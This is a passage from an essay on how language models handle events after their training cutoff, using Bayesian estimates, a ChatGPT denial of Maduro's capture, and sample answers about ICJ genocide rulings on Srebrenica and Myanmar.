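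A change does not always make the old answer wrong, because an army can lose a town and retake it. If control passes back and forth between two armies, the old answer is wrong only after an odd number of changes. The chance of that is (1 − e^(−2*rt*)) / 2, or 49 per cent after a year if *r* is 2, so a year-old answer about who holds the town would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

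The time *t* has to run from the effective cutoff, not the stated one. For GPT-OSS-120B, the effective cutoff was ten months earlier. One month after the stated cutoff, a developer counting from that date would put the chance of a change in the town at 15 per cent. If the model knew nothing from those ten months, the correct figure would be 84 per cent.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, but courts don't issue judgments at a constant rate. By mid-2026 the ICJ had finished its hearings in the Myanmar case, and a judgment could have come in any week. In South Africa's case against Israel, the written arguments alone run until May 2029. A model using an average rate for genocide cases would give the same warning about both. It should use the court's calendar if it knows it, and a rough rate only if there is no calendar.

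A model should give the date of its information at the start of an answer about front lines, because they move quickly. It can mention the date in passing when it reports a final judgment, because those hardly ever change. It doesn't need precise rates of change to make this distinction.

### When a user mentions an event the model has no record of

When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, it treated the event's absence from its stored knowledge as evidence that it had not happened. For events after the cutoff, such an absence is not evidence, because real and invented events would both be missing. The user's question is some evidence that the event happened, since people are more likely to mention an event if it did.

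All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that some dramatic event has happened since the cutoff. If it has, there is a 50 per cent chance that a user will mention it. If it hasn't, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the user will mention it anyway, because of a rumour, a mistake or a trick. The probability that the event is real, once a user has mentioned it, is:

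(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

In 100,000 such conversations, 2,000 would take place after a real event, and in 1,000 of those the user would mention it. In the other 98,000, 98 users would mention an event that never happened. So 1,000 of the 1,098 users who mentioned an event would be right, and a model that told all of them "that didn't happen" would be wrong about 91 per cent of the time.

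The result depends heavily on how often people mention false events. If the rate is 5 per cent, as it might be while a fake video is spreading, 4,900 users would mention an event that never happened, and the chance that a reported event is real would fall to 17 per cent. The model shouldn't assume the user is right. But a flat denial would still be wrong in about one conversation in six, and the event is more than eight times as likely as it was before the user mentioned it.

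OpenAI's August 2026 update clarified how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises", and a model should reply differently to each kind. It should correct the claim that the ICJ found no genocide at Srebrenica, because that claim is false. If a user mentions a raid last night that the model has no information about, the premise is only unsupported, and the model should not correct it as if it were false.

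A search can do more than careful wording. Suppose news sites report 99 per cent of real events of this size within a day and never report false ones. If the model searches a day later and finds nothing, the probability that the event is real falls from 91 per cent to about 9. In the first hour, perhaps only half of real events would have been reported, so finding nothing lowers the probability only to 84 per cent. An empty search soon after an alleged attack is therefore a poor reason to call it a hoax.

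A model without search could have answered the question about Maduro like this:

> I have no record of this, but it would have happened after my information ends in September 2024, so I can't tell you whether it did. Maduro was president as of that date.

### The ICJ question with and without search

Suppose a model's training data end in June 2026, and in December 2026 someone asks it, "Has the ICJ ever held a state responsible for genocide?"

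A bad answer from a model without search would be "No, the ICJ has never held a state responsible for genocide." The Court's judgment against Myanmar made this false in November, and the 2007 ruling on Serbia had already made it imprecise.

An over-hedged answer might be "Genocide is a complex and contested legal question. Experts disagree, and my information may be outdated, so please consult official sources." Nothing in it is false, but the reader learns nothing about either case, and might think that lawyers still dispute whether the ICJ found genocide at Srebrenica. A good answer limits the doubt to the part that could have changed:

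> As of June 2026, the International Court of Justice had not held any state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it found that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent the genocide and to cooperate in punishing it. The Court held hearings in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar in January 2026 and had not ruled by the time my information ends, though it may have since.

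The sentence about Srebrenica has no hedge, because a newer ruling about Myanmar would not change it. From the last two sentences, the reader learns which case to look up. A model whose data end in 2021 could also name the pending case, but its data would cover only the interim order and would not show how close the judgment was.

With search, a model can still give the bad answer if it relies on an article from before the judgment. An over-hedged answer would be "Some reports suggest that the ICJ may have found Myanmar responsible, although Myanmar disputes this." That makes a published judgment look like a rumour. Myanmar's objection is about whether the judges were right, and it has no bearing on whether they ruled. After reading the judgment or the Court's summary of it, the model should write something like this:

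> Yes. On 19 November 2026 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017. Myanmar is the first state the Court has held responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent and punish the genocide at Srebrenica, but not for committing it.

This answer needs no warning about a training cutoff, because the model has checked. If the search fails or returns nothing relevant, the model should go back to the earlier answer and add that it tried to find a newer ruling and couldn't. The answer can call Myanmar the first state that the Court held responsible for committing genocide without giving a date, but "the only state" would need one because a later ruling could make it false.
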